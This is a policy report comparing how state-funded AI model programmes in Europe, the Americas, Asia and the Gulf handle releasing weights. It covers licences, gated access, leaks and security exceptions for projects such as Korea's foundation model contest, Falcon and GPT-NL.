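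Any binding duty to release Amália's weights would be in the contracts between the Portuguese state and the universities, or in the recovery plan that Portugal agreed with the EU. The recovery fund pays governments when they reach agreed milestones, and the deadline for reaching them was 31 August 2026. The Commission had leverage until then if a milestone required a published model, but if it required only a working one, Portugal could have met it by giving civil servants access through a website. Reading the signed documents would do more to settle whether release is required for Amália than for any other project.

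### The Allen Institute for AI and Latam-GPT

The United States has no national model in the European sense, but it does fund open ones. In August 2025 the federal National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, with $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. Ai2 is to build fully open models for scientific research over five years and release their data, code and documentation.

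Ai2 had been publishing its OLMo models with their weights, training data and code since early 2024, and it won the NSF award partly to continue doing so. The award probably made this practice an obligation, because an NSF award formally includes the proposal on which it is based. Ai2 could not close its models without departing from the project that the NSF agreed to fund, though the two could agree to change the project.

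The NSF's general rules would require much less. Under the policy in force when it made the award, researchers must share primary data with others within a reasonable time, but the NSF only encourages them to share software. It may approve exceptions to protect people's rights, the validity of results or the legitimate interests of investigators. These exceptions do not cover danger to the public, but the NSF negotiates the terms of large awards individually and could add one that does. The American arrangement therefore has stricter publication requirements than Apertus, but is more flexible than a statute because the NSF and Ai2 can amend it.

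Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) presented Latam-GPT in February 2026, after developing it with contributors from across Latin America. Chile's research agency supports CENIA, and CAF, a development bank owned by governments in the region, helped fund the model. Its direct budget was reportedly around half a million dollars. Because so many countries supplied text and expertise, no single government could easily impose a release rule, and openness appears to be CENIA's own choice. Openness also gave contributors something in return, since an archive in Peru has little reason to give its texts to a model that only a Chilean institute can use.

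CENIA's choice of licence is also limited, because it reportedly built Latam-GPT by further training Llama 3.1, which Meta publishes under its own licence. Anyone who distributes a model made from Llama 3.1 must pass on Meta's terms, credit Llama and follow Meta's list of forbidden uses, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. CENIA could decide whether to publish the model, but it could not replace those terms with Apache 2.0. A Latin American funder that wanted a true open-source licence would have had to require a different base model.

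### The terms compared

| Programme | What developers must publish, or chose to | Deadline | Ways to withhold the weights | What the state gave | Condition or choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI Grand Challenge (2023) | Weights under a non-commercial licence, or research findings | After the 12 months of training | Publish findings instead | €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours for each of four winners | Weak condition |
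| Frontier AI Grand Challenge (2026), won by EUROPA | Open weights and architecture; no licence announced | None announced; Domyn plans June 2027 | None announced; the AI Act offers an argument | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year | Condition |
| OpenEuroLLM | Model under an open licence; the group adds data, code and documentation | During the grant | None in the call's summary | Up to €25 million under the call, at a 50–75% funding rate | Condition for the model, mostly choice for the rest |
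| Apertus | Weights, code, data scripts and snapshots, under Apache 2.0 for the first version | None known | The team can decide not to publish the next version | Over 10 million GPU hours, and money from the ETH Board | Probably choice |
| ALIA | Weights and training code under Apache 2.0; data under mixed licences | None known | The ministry can change its policy | About €10 million, and time on MareNostrum 5 | Probably choice |
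| Amália | A model that its makers describe as open source | Government target of mid-2026 | Depends on the universities' contracts and the EU recovery plan | About €5.5 million | Stated policy, possibly a condition |
| Ai2's models for science | Weights, data, code and documentation | During the five-year award | Amend the award with the NSF | $75 million, beside $77 million from Nvidia | Choice that became a condition |
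| Latam-GPT | Weights, reportedly on Meta's Llama terms | None known | CENIA can decide not to publish the next version | Support for CENIA, and money from CAF | Probably choice |

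## What programmes in Asia and the Gulf require

The European Commission's Frontier challenge made open weights a condition of entry. South Korea's science ministry instead has companies compete for state support, and a company improves its chances by offering to open its model. Elsewhere in Asia and the Gulf, most funders seem to let developers decide whether to open their models.

### The Korean contest

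South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT opened applications for its Independent AI Foundation Model project on 20 June 2025. A foundation model is a large general model that other people adapt to particular jobs. Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works* reports that teams could choose their own methods but had to aim for at least 95 per cent of the performance of global models released in the previous six months. The ministry planned to support up to five teams and to reduce the number through evaluations every six months.

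Fifteen consortia applied to Korea's national AI foundation model project, and five won. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* put their combined support at 200 billion won, then about $145 million. Much of it is in kind. Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* lists shared datasets, broadcast video for training, and either 512 or 1,024 Nvidia processors per team, depending on the processor type. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got no processors at first because they had won a separate contract to rent processors to the project.

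| Date | Decision | Teams left |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The ministry picks five of 15 bidders | Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI, LG AI Research |
| January 2026 | It cuts Naver Cloud and NC AI | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage |
| February 2026 | It adds Motif Technologies after a second call | The same three and Motif |
| August 2026 | It cuts Motif | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage |
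| End of 2026 (planned) | Third evaluation | Two |

Each evaluation awards 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for the judgement of outside experts and 25 for the experience of users. In January LG led with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7. The August result was much closer, and a different team won each part. Each surviving team receives about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors for the second half of 2026, which the ministry values at roughly 40 billion won, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match*.

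### Openness as part of the bid

Asia Business Daily's account of the June 2025 call describes the future models as "open source-oriented", which is an aim, not an obligation. But openness affected scoring and funding. Bidders had to explain how they would contribute to the nation, for example by improving public access to AI, and the ministry scored those plans. The government's share of the cost varied with the company's size and the level of openness it offered, so a more open bidder presumably had to pay less of its own money.

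The ministry also planned to count, at each evaluation, how many derivative models others had built. That would have indirectly rewarded publishing a model's weights, because outsiders can freely build on a model only if they have them.

In August 2025 the Korean ministry said it had rated the winners highly for proposing open-source policies that let other companies use their models commercially. Openness was not one of the four selection criteria, which were technical capability, objectives, strategy, and "expected impact and contribution plans", the closest to openness. Open release was therefore an offer by the bidders, which the ministry scored and partly paid for. It became a duty only if the ministry wrote it into the project agreement, which it had the chance to do when it settled each team's scope and support after choosing the winners.

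The ministry later took a firmer position. In March 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that the project would publish its models as open source in August. According to ZDNet Korea's *정부, 소버린 AI 모델 8월 오픈소스로 푼다…'모두의 AI' 본격화*, the ministry would put them on Hugging Face by default, for anyone worldwide to download, but was still working out how open they should be. Because the ministry was still deciding this nine months after the call, it had probably not fixed the terms in the first agreements.

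Releasing to a worldwide audience was also new. When SK Telecom (2025) unveiled its first model for the project, it promised to release it as open source to "companies across Korea's AI ecosystem" and to disclose part of the training data. A model posted on Hugging Face under a permissive licence cannot be limited to Korean companies.

### Four teams, three kinds of licence

By 31 July 2026 all four remaining teams had put the weights of their second-round models on Hugging Face. 서 (2026) compared the terms in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*.

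| Team and model | Weights (billions) | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research, K-Exaone 2.0 | 750 | Apache 2.0 |
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 688 | Apache 2.0 |
| Motif, Motif 3 Beta | 314 | Personal, educational and non-commercial research use; businesses need written permission |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 250 | Upstage's own licence, adapted from Apache 2.0; commercial use allowed, but derivative models must carry the Solar name |

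LG used its own licence for its first-round model and switched to Apache 2.0 just before the second evaluation. It may have switched to gain points in the evaluation or to attract more users.

Motif, by contrast, published a model that businesses could not use without permission. Five months earlier, in February, it had won the vacant fourth place against Trillion Labs, another Korean start-up, partly because the ministry's experts saw more potential in it for the domestic AI industry. ZDNet Korea's *모티프테크놀로지스, 독파모 정예팀 합류…'K-AI' 독자 모델 경쟁 가속* highlighted its promise to publish weights, code and optimisation libraries as *commercial* open source. The published model's name includes "Beta", so Motif may have planned freer terms for a final version.

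The ministry cut Motif in August, but nothing it announced links that decision to the licence. Motif scored highest of the four on the main international benchmark, but the ministry said it had lost on usability and practical usefulness. 안 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* that the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, declined to break the scores down further. A narrow licence could have counted against practical usefulness, but if it did, the other teams received no clear signal of it.

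The Korean system seems to reward openness most strongly when teams apply. The January and August evaluations had no separate heading for derivative models or licences, though the experts may have weighed them within their 35 points. The call for the fourth team asked for a contribution to the domestic AI industry but did not name open release, according to Asia Business Daily's *One More Elite Team to Be Recruited for 'Independent AI Foundation Model'*. A funder that wants to score openness should check at every later stage whether the team has done what it offered, and say in advance how many points the team will lose if it has not.

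### The "from scratch" rule

Korea's originality rule is separate from its openness rule, but the two are easy to confuse because arguments about both involve weights and open-source licences. The originality rule required teams to design their models themselves and train them from newly initialised weights, which Koreans in the debate call "from scratch". The openness terms cover the release of the finished models.

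Naver Cloud's model did not meet the originality rule. It could handle images and sound as well as text, using encoders, components that turn a picture or a recording into numbers the language model can use. Naver took finished encoders from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models, and left their weights frozen, meaning it did not train them again. Digital Today reported that the ministry refused to recognise either this method or models that are merely fine-tuned versions of foreign ones.

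Naver had broken no licence, and the ministry accepted that the encoders were free to use. But The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* quotes Ryu as saying that the team should have reset the weights and rebuilt them with its own data. Naver would have failed this test even if it had published all its files. Motif received high marks for technical independence although it forbade commercial use.

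Learning from an open model proved hard to distinguish from copying one. Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG AI Research discloses details of K-Exaone* (2026) reported claims that Upstage's model resembled one from China's Zhipu AI and that SK Telecom's configuration was close to DeepSeek's. An unnamed industry representative told Asia Business Daily that all five first-round teams appeared to have started from Chinese designs. Asia Business Daily's *"Reference Allowed"... Government Proposes a Compromise* reported that in late January a senior official proposed letting teams use global open models as long as they demonstrated their own capabilities, including in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Lee Jaehui, a computer scientist at Seoul National University, said that too much emphasis on independence was unreasonable in a field where using open models is standard.

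The ministry's originality test also affects release terms, because it requires a model to be free of outside licensing constraints so that Korea keeps control of it. A Korean team therefore never inherits terms like those Chile's CENIA had to accept when it built on Llama, and it can choose Apache 2.0 or a closed model without a foreign company's permission.

The originality rule also makes publication more consequential. A team that publishes a fine-tuned version of Qwen usually adds little to what people could already download from Alibaba, but a model of 750 billion weights trained from scratch could in principle have abilities that no earlier open model had. So far, the Korean models trail the leading American ones by a wide margin.

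### From matching funds to shares

On 2 October 2026 Ryu told reporters that the contest would continue and that the third evaluation would still choose two teams. He also described a new "frontier AI" project, for which the government has budgeted about 4.7 trillion won (roughly $3 billion) and expects private investors to match that amount. He said that matching the American giants was unrealistic and that the target was to come close to the best Chinese models, including the open ones (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*).

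The state would invest in this project as a shareholder. In the current contest, the government can adjust its share of the costs according to how open a team is. As a shareholder, it would own part of a company whose value may depend on selling something that others cannot download for free. With a large enough stake, the state could still vote to publish the weights, but doing so could reduce its return.

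Ryu also described the model as a national-security and strategic asset. Officials who see a model this way may find it strange to publish it, but a government can also consider an open model strategic if it makes the country's companies less dependent on foreign suppliers. The ministry has not decided who may take part in the frontier project or how it will choose participants. It can still write a release condition, and any exceptions, before any company has a contract.

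The Korean government is also creating demand for the models it has paid for. In July 2026 it invited companies to run "AI for Everyone", a free service for the whole population. *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망* (박, 2026) reports that at least 80 per cent of the models behind the service must be Korean, that bidders with a higher Korean share score better, and that foreign models are allowed only where no Korean one will do. Ha Jung-woo, the president's AI adviser, pointed out in March that ordinary citizens cannot do much with a file of weights. The companies will give them hosted access, so the government could stop releasing the weights of future models and still keep the service running. Start-ups and universities that build on the weights would lose the most from that change.

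### Japan's GENIAC and LLM-jp

Japan's industry ministry and its industrial research funding agency, NEDO, launched the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) in February 2024. GENIAC subsidises computing for companies and research groups that develop models, and brings them together to share what they learn. It has supported many projects at once, without a knockout contest like Korea's.

GENIAC also has no counterpart to the Korean originality rule. The NEDO budget line that pays for GENIAC funds a project by Asilla, a Japanese company that sells software for security cameras. According to NEDO's *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発*, Asilla will take models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and train them further on its eight million clips of unusual events, so that they can recognise what is happening in front of a camera. The company will add the result to its own product and sell it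 to shopping centres and office buildings.

The ministry that paid for this wanted a stronger security industry, and Asilla has an obvious reason not to hand its data advantage to rivals. Other recipients published their models. Stockmark, a Tokyo company, released a 100-billion-parameter model under the permissive MIT licence, while Preferred Networks limited its own GENIAC model to non-commercial use. These differences suggest that each recipient, not the programme, decides how open its model will be. Applicants who want to be certain should still read the current grant terms, because NEDO can change them from one round to the next.

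LLM-jp is a research community around Japan's National Institute of Informatics, a public institute in Tokyo. It began in 2023 with a commitment to publish its models, data, tools, discussions and failures, and anyone who accepts that purpose may join. GENIAC funded products like Asilla's and also supported LLM-jp's largest early model, which has 172 billion weights and is one of the most open models in the world. LLM-jp's openness comes from its founding policy, which the researchers would have to abandon publicly to withhold a model.

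That policy gives outsiders more assurance than a minister's promise, since the people who would have to break it joined because of it. But it is still custom and stated policy, with little legal force. If a future LLM-jp model turned out to be hazardous, no known funding term would force the institute to publish it.

### India, Singapore and Taiwan

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about 104 billion rupees (then around $1.25 billion) over five years. Part of the mission subsidises computing for selected teams to train Indian models. In April 2025 it chose its first team, the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam, which received the use of 4,096 Nvidia processors. BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, had started with money from the science department and later won a much larger award from the mission.

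BharatGen and Sarvam have different reasons to release their models openly. The government presented BharatGen from the start as a public good, and its academic researchers want other people to use their work. Sarvam has private investors and sells services, but in early 2026 it released its models of 30 and 105 billion weights under Apache 2.0. It may have done so to win developers who will later pay for hosting and support, and the mission may also have required it. Sarvam's agreement for computing time is the first place to check what India requires, because ministers talk about open and sovereign models together without saying which a team has agreed to deliver.

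Singapore's SEA-LION covers the languages of Southeast Asia. AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, builds it with money from the National Research Foundation, as part of a S$70 million plan that the government announced in December 2023. AI Singapore trained the first versions from scratch and published them under the MIT licence, then built later ones on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

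AI Singapore could choose any licence for its early SEA-LION models, but versions built on Llama or Gemma carry Meta's or Google's terms, just as Latam-GPT carries Meta's. The terms for a Vietnamese company using SEA-LION can therefore depend on which version it downloads. Building on Llama and Gemma was still a reasonable choice, because a small country gets a far better model by starting from a strong one.

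Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council started TAIDE in 2023 to give the island a chatbot in traditional Chinese characters that did not depend on Chinese companies. The council commissions and pays for the project, and a public laboratory, the National Center for High-performance Computing, leads the work, so there is no independent company that must be required by contract to publish. The team has built on Llama and later on Gemma. TAIDE's release is best read as government policy, with conditions for users that the team has chosen within limits set by Meta and Google.

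### Falcon and K2 Think

The Technology Innovation Institute, which develops Falcon, belongs to the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council. Falcon's funder, owner and developer are all part of the same state. A funding condition works because the funder can withhold money from a developer that wants to do something else, but in Abu Dhabi both would answer to the same leadership.

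Falcon is open because the emirate of Abu Dhabi decided that it should be. The models brought Abu Dhabi attention in 2023, when few other states had anything comparable, and they have helped it recruit researchers and present itself as an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. The institute that develops Falcon dropped a royalty clause from the licence of an early model soon after release. It could tighten the terms for the next model just as quickly, without breaching any contract with the companies that build on Falcon.

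The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in the same emirate, developed K2 Think with G42, the Abu Dhabi company that also backs Domyn. They released it in September 2025 as a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. They built it by further training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, and published K2 Think's 32 billion weights, training data and code under the same licence.

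The university could have kept its version private, so K2 Think was also open by choice. Its makers advertised it as a contribution to the UAE's AI ambitions, but it would have failed Korea's originality rule. They seem to have taken that objection seriously, because the second version, released in January 2026, starts from the university's own base model.

K2 Think also shows how much a state can gain from another country's open models. Its makers started with a strong, free model from Alibaba and worked on the part they could improve. A government that closed its own models for safety but kept building on Chinese ones would still benefit, as long as Alibaba kept publishing them.

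### Industrial policy in place of open science

| Programme | Who builds the model | Why the model is open | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's contest | Companies with university partners | Bidders offer openness; the ministry scores it and adjusts its share of the costs | The team's own weights |
| GENIAC | Mostly companies | Apparently each recipient's choice | Own or foreign |
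| LLM-jp | Public research institute and volunteers | Founding policy | Own |
| IndiaAI Mission | Start-ups and universities | Promises by teams; possibly their agreements | Own, for Sarvam |
| SEA-LION | National programme at a university | Programme policy | Own at first, then Llama, Gemma and Qwen |
| TAIDE | Public computing centre | Government policy | Llama, then Gemma |
| Falcon | State institute | Government policy | Own |
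| K2 Think | University with G42 | Makers' choice | Qwen, then own |

European funders' presumption of openness comes from science policy, whereas officials in Seoul and Tokyo start from the needs of national industry. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*, Bae told a parliamentary hearing in July 2025 that the aim was to secure outstanding domestic models and an open environment for start-ups, small companies and academics. Openness in this scheme lets others benefit from the subsidy besides the few companies that receive it directly.

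The contrast is not absolute. The Frontier challenge is also industrial policy, with a private company as its winner, and LLM-jp and BharatGen would fit easily into a European research programme. But the reason for requiring openness matters when circumstances change. A rule that treats publication as owed to taxpayers still applies when a company could earn more by keeping its model closed, whereas a ministry that requires openness to strengthen industry can consistently drop the requirement as soon as another means looks better.

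Judging by their licences, the models in the Korean contest belong to LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, which grant the public its rights to them. If one of these companies decided not to release the weights of its next model, the ministry could lower its score or stop lending it processors, but it probably could not publish the weights itself. A funder that wants to be able to do so has to secure a copy and the right to release it at the start.

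### Security exceptions

None of these programmes has publicly stated an exception for dangerous models. This has little effect at present for Falcon, TAIDE, SEA-LION, K2 Think and LLM-jp, because whoever decides to publish a model can also decide not to. In India and under GENIAC, it would matter only if a team's agreement requires the team to publish.

In the Korean contest, a team that found its model could help someone make a biological weapon could withhold the weights, because it had volunteered to release them. But it would be competing against two rivals that had published theirs, and it would risk losing its state-supplied processors, with no rule protecting it from being penalised for caution. It could also publish the weights and hope that the tests had exaggerated the danger. The ministry could remove most of this pressure by treating a withheld model as open when scoring, provided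 an outside body had confirmed the danger.

The ministry's scoring in January included safety, through benchmarks run by the National Information Society Agency, a public body, that also covered reliability, mathematics and reasoning. Safety was a small part of the total, though, so a team could make up for a poor result with good mathematics. The timing is also a weakness, because the four teams posted their second-round weights by 31 July and the ministry evaluated the models in August. LG said it had worked hard on safety before release, according to Herald Business' *LG AI Research unveils K-EXAONE 2.0 with 750 billion parameters*, and the other teams may have run their own tests. But if the August evaluation had found a serious hazard, the weights would already have been on Hugging Face for days or weeks.

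## Choosing between full publication, restrictive licences and gated access

The four Korean teams posted their weights before the ministry had tested the models, and the weights could not be recalled afterwards. A funder that wants more control can choose a narrower form of release, and public developers have tried several. Most of these were designed to protect authors or income, and they do much less to prevent deliberate misuse.

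### Six forms of release

In the table below, a determined misuser is someone willing to lie on a form, break a contract and spend some money on computers.

| Form | What outsiders get | What a determined misuser still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Weights, code, documentation, and the training data or a reproducible account of it | Nothing is out of reach |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Weights, with the right to use, change and sell them | Nothing is out of reach |
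| Restrictive licence | Weights, with limits on use | Build an open business on the model without risking a legal claim |
| Gated release | Weights, after giving a name, accepting terms or winning approval | Get the file from its maker without giving some identity; a copy from someone else works just as well |
| Hosted access | Answers, through a website or programming interface | Retrain the model, run it unobserved, or keep it once the operator closes the account |
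| Closed | Nothing | Use the model at all, short of theft or help from an insider |

*Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid* (van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues, 2026), a TNO report for the Dutch interior ministry, sorts models on a five-step scale from closed source, such as GPT-5, to fully open source, such as OLMo and Apertus. The scale mostly measures how much a developer discloses, which is what an official choosing a model needs to know, but the differences between the steps with downloadable weights don't matter for misuse.

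Hosted access does the most to hinder misuse because the operator can monitor use and intervene. Someone can still word a request to evade the filters, split a task across several accounts so that each part looks harmless, or train another model on thousands of collected answers. These methods are slower and riskier for the misuser than running a private copy. The protection disappears if the same weights are also available for download, and a developer can decide separately whether to offer hosted access and whether to release the weights, as DeepSeek has done.

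### What a licence can do

A licence lets other people copy a work on certain terms, and the owner can sue those who ignore them. To sue, the owner has to notice the breach, identify the person responsible and bring that person before a court. With language models, the owner usually fails to notice the breach, because a downloaded model runs without contacting its maker and the text it generates carries no reliable sign of where it came from.

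*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, concludes that technical access to a model's weights matters more than legal restrictions on them. Its example is Llama, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used even though Meta's licence prohibits military use. The report adds that standard open-source licences were designed to settle copyright and redistribution, not to police particular applications.

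The law is also unclear on whether a licence binds everyone who uses the weights. Copyright protects what people create, and many lawyers doubt that it covers model weights, which a training run produces automatically. If it does not, the licence binds only as a contract between the maker and whoever accepted it, and someone who got the file from another user may never have agreed to the terms.

Even a perfectly enforceable licence would deter companies rather than criminals. Someone planning a poisoning already risks decades in prison, so a claim for breach of licence adds nothing, whereas a bank has lawyers who read the terms and a reputation to lose. Restrictive licences therefore work quite well for their usual purpose, which is to make companies pay or stay away. They also have a modest use against abuse. A maker whose terms forbid certain uses has grounds to ask Hugging Face or a cloud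 company to take down an offending version, which keeps it from people who would not search for it elsewhere.

### How gates fail

Under gated access, the developer releases the weights only after learning something about who wants them. Hugging Face offers automatic gating, where users get the weights as soon as they fill in a form, and manual gating, where the developer decides on each request. Automatic gating records users' answers without verifying them, while manual review lets the developer check an applicant's employer and refuse the request.

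Gated access fails if anyone who has received the weights leaks them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 a compressed copy of an unreleased model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy carried a watermark. A watermark can help a company trace a leak, but it cannot stop the leaked file from circulating.

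Under gated access, the risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of holders. If each holder independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* holders would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 5 per cent for ten holders and 92 per cent for 500. The 0.5 per cent is invented, and real leaks depend on how badly people want the model, but if access is broad enough to serve a country's researchers, the weights of a valuable model are unlikely to stay contained for long.

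The good record of existing gates is weak evidence that gating prevents leaks. People have little reason to leak a national model when they can download a better one from Alibaba. If a gated national model became more capable than any downloadable model, the incentive to leak it would rise just when the gate mattered most.

Gated access discourages casual misuse, delays wide circulation, and lets a developer watch what a small group does with a model before deciding whether to release it more widely. It also gives the developer a list of people to warn if something goes wrong. But approving a user does not ensure that the model stays safe afterwards. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard tests often missed the damage. An approved town hall could therefore run an unsafe version without knowing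 it.

### Falcon, TAIDE and PLLuM

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-40B in May 2023 under its own licence, which asked commercial users for 10 per cent of the revenue they earned from the model above $1 million a year. Within days it replaced those terms with Apache 2.0. For the much larger Falcon-180B, released that September, it added two restrictions to the text of Apache 2.0. Users had to follow an acceptable use policy, which forbids breaking the law, exploiting minors, harassment, and spreading falsehoods to harm people. Companies also needed separate permission to sell access to the model as a shared service, although they could run it inside their own products.

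The hosting restriction in Falcon 180B's licence looks commercially motivated. Two months after the model's release, Abu Dhabi's research council launched a company, AI71, to sell services based on Falcon. The restriction probably did more to limit casual access than the list of forbidden uses. The model needs expensive machines, so most people could reach it only through a hosting company, and hosting companies respect licences. Someone with enough hardware was bound only by the acceptable use policy, which they could ignore.

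Taiwan's TAIDE has its own licence, but many of the terms come from Meta. The team published its first 7-billion-parameter model in April 2024 under a "community licence agreement" for models derived from Llama, which users accept on Hugging Face before downloading. The licence allows commercial use. Because the model was built from Llama 2, Meta's conditions also apply, including bans on military use and the development of illegal weapons. Users therefore promise to avoid some of the most dangerous uses of a model, but Chinese military researchers allegedly broke the same kind of promise.

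Poland's digital ministry funded the PLLuM family of language models and presented it in February 2025. A consortium of Polish universities and institutes built the models on Llama and on models from Mistral. The developers had collected about 150 billion tokens of Polish text, but judged that copyright allowed them to use only around 30 billion for commercial models, so they trained two lines. The fully licensed line used the smaller collection and is released under Apache 2.0 or, for models based on Llama, Meta's licence. The models with "nc" in their names used the whole collection, and their Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use.

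This arrangement suits the funder. Universities get the model trained on more Polish text, companies get one they can sell, and people whose writing was left out of the commercial model get some protection from commercial exploitation. That protection depends entirely on companies' honesty, since a firm can download an "nc" model as easily as a student can. If the funder had insisted on an open-source licence for everything, it would have been left with only the version trained on a fifth of the Polish text.

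Researchers at Vytautas Magnus University in Lithuania wrote the *NewGenLTU Open RAIL-M License* (2026) for models funded by the EU's recovery fund. RAIL stands for Responsible AI Licence, a type that lets people use and share a model but forbids certain uses and requires them to pass on those restrictions when they share it. The preamble lists limits on the datasets, the EU's AI Act, data protection and copyright as the reasons for the licence.

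### GPT-SW3 and GPT-NL

Two public developers have restricted access to their models. AI Sweden started with restricted access to GPT-SW3 and later opened it, whereas the makers of GPT-NL in the Netherlands announced an open model but are now releasing the weights only under supervision.

AI Sweden called its first release, at the turn of 2022 to 2023, a pre-release for research and evaluation. It invited applications from organisations and individuals in the Nordic language-technology community who could help test the models and report what worked. Approved applicants received the weights under a modified RAIL licence. The documentation warned of bias and unsafe output, the usual concerns about language models at the time. By 2024 AI Sweden had dropped the application requirement, and outside observers classed the model as open. The trial period was sensible because publication cannot be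 undone, so testers' reports can only influence the decision if the trial comes first.

TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023) promised an open model and verifiable use of AI, with €13.5 million from the economic affairs ministry. TNO builds the model with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI). Computer Weekly reported at the time that the project's founder promised to make the source data and the algorithm completely public, but the reported promise did not cover the weights.

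The partners have kept much of that narrower promise. They publish the source code, and Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) describe a public training corpus that anyone can download from Hugging Face under a permissive licence. They planned to publish only information about the copyrighted text. According to TNO's project page, *GPT-NL*, people will get the weights under a "controlled licence". Most makers of open-weight models take nearly the opposite approach, giving away the weights and keeping the data private.

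The project page says that the licence lets TNO know who uses the model and tell them about changes, for instance after someone withdraws data, without compromising "security or regulatory compliance". The page does not define security. The other reasons are in the project's agreements.

- **Copyright.** Dutch news publishers supplied decades of articles. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) mentions strict agreements to stop anyone technically extracting the articles from the model. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) describes the resulting measures as protection against extraction through prompts. People with the weights would have far more ways to try.
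- **Revenue.** The publishers took no payment in advance. According to Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), an analysis from a European digital-policy organisation, data contributors share half of the net licence income. Computer Weekly adds that the fees must cover running costs, because the subsidy conditions require it. The universities' library consortium UKB (2026) understands the plan as paid use for companies and free use for non-commercial users such as researchers.
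- **Withdrawal of data.** The team first hoped that contributors could leave at any time. TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) explains why that failed: the team cannot keep retraining the model, and it would also have to make sure that every customer used the latest version. A contributor who leaves now gets either measures that keep its content out of the model's output, or continued payment until a new version appears.

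The best argument for gated access in any of these cases is that the developer can contact users and require them to update. The Apertus team does not know who its users are, so it can only ask them to check for a privacy filter every six months. TNO will know whom to contact and can make updating a condition of the licence. A customer could still ignore a notice to update, but TNO would have a contract with that customer and know how to reach them.

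TNO left the Dutch Wikipedia out of GPT-NL's training data so that it could keep the weights back. It assumed that Wikipedia's licence, which requires people to share adaptations on the same terms, might oblige it to release the model as open source. Open Future, whose analysis reports this, thinks the assumption is almost certainly wrong. The project also declined to use text from the open web that European law would have let it use unless its authors objected. In benchmark results from late 2025, GPT-NL did worse than the smaller of the two Apertus models on all four Dutch-language tests compared, and scored barely above random guessing on factual knowledge. Those results predate the final stage of training, and the two models differ in other ways, so Open Future does not claim to have proved that the missing data caused the lower scores.

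Van der Weide and colleagues note that the AI Act's lighter treatment of free and open-source models generally depends on making them available without payment. On that reading, a gated model with a licence fee would not qualify.

Access to GPT-NL is limited for now. The first five pilots began in February 2026, two of them at TNO and the NFI themselves and three financed by the interior ministry. TNO staff install the model on the customers' own machines. A public version is expected at the end of the year, according to *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL* (2026), a notice from CENL, the association of European national libraries. That version may not be fully public, since ANP's *Overheidsinstanties gaan proefdraaien met Nederlands AI-model* reports that private individuals will not get access.

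### The three closed projects

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* names the three closed projects in the CNAS count: Brazil's SoberanIA (closed at launch), Oman's Moein, and a Vietnamese administrative pilot by Viettel. It doesn't explain why they were closed, and the developers don't seem to have done so publicly, though the project descriptions allow cautious guesses.

Default secrecy explains the closure of Moein, Viettel's model and SoberanIA at least as well as fear of misuse does. Moein is for internal government use. A ministry building an assistant for its own staff may never have considered publishing it, and if it trained the model on official documents, it would have a strong privacy reason not to. Viettel, which belongs to Vietnam's defence ministry, was running a pilot, and organisations seldom publish what they are still testing. SoberanIA, which began with the government of the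 Brazilian state of Piauí, was closed "at launch", so its makers may have opened it later or may still intend to.

### What has made public developers hold back

| Project | What the developer restricted | Reason, stated or apparent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3, first release | Who could have the weights | Stated: testing and feedback |
| Falcon-180B | Selling hosted access; forbidden uses | Apparent: revenue, for the hosting clause |
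| TAIDE | Forbidden uses | Apparent: Meta's terms for Llama |
| PLLuM, "nc" models | Commercial use | Stated: copyright in the training text |
| Lithuanian models | Forbidden uses | Stated: dataset limits, the AI Act, data protection, copyright |
| GPT-NL | Who can have the weights | Stated: contact with users, data withdrawal, publishers' rights, running costs, "security" |
| SoberanIA, Moein, Viettel's pilot | Everything | None stated; internal use or an early stage |

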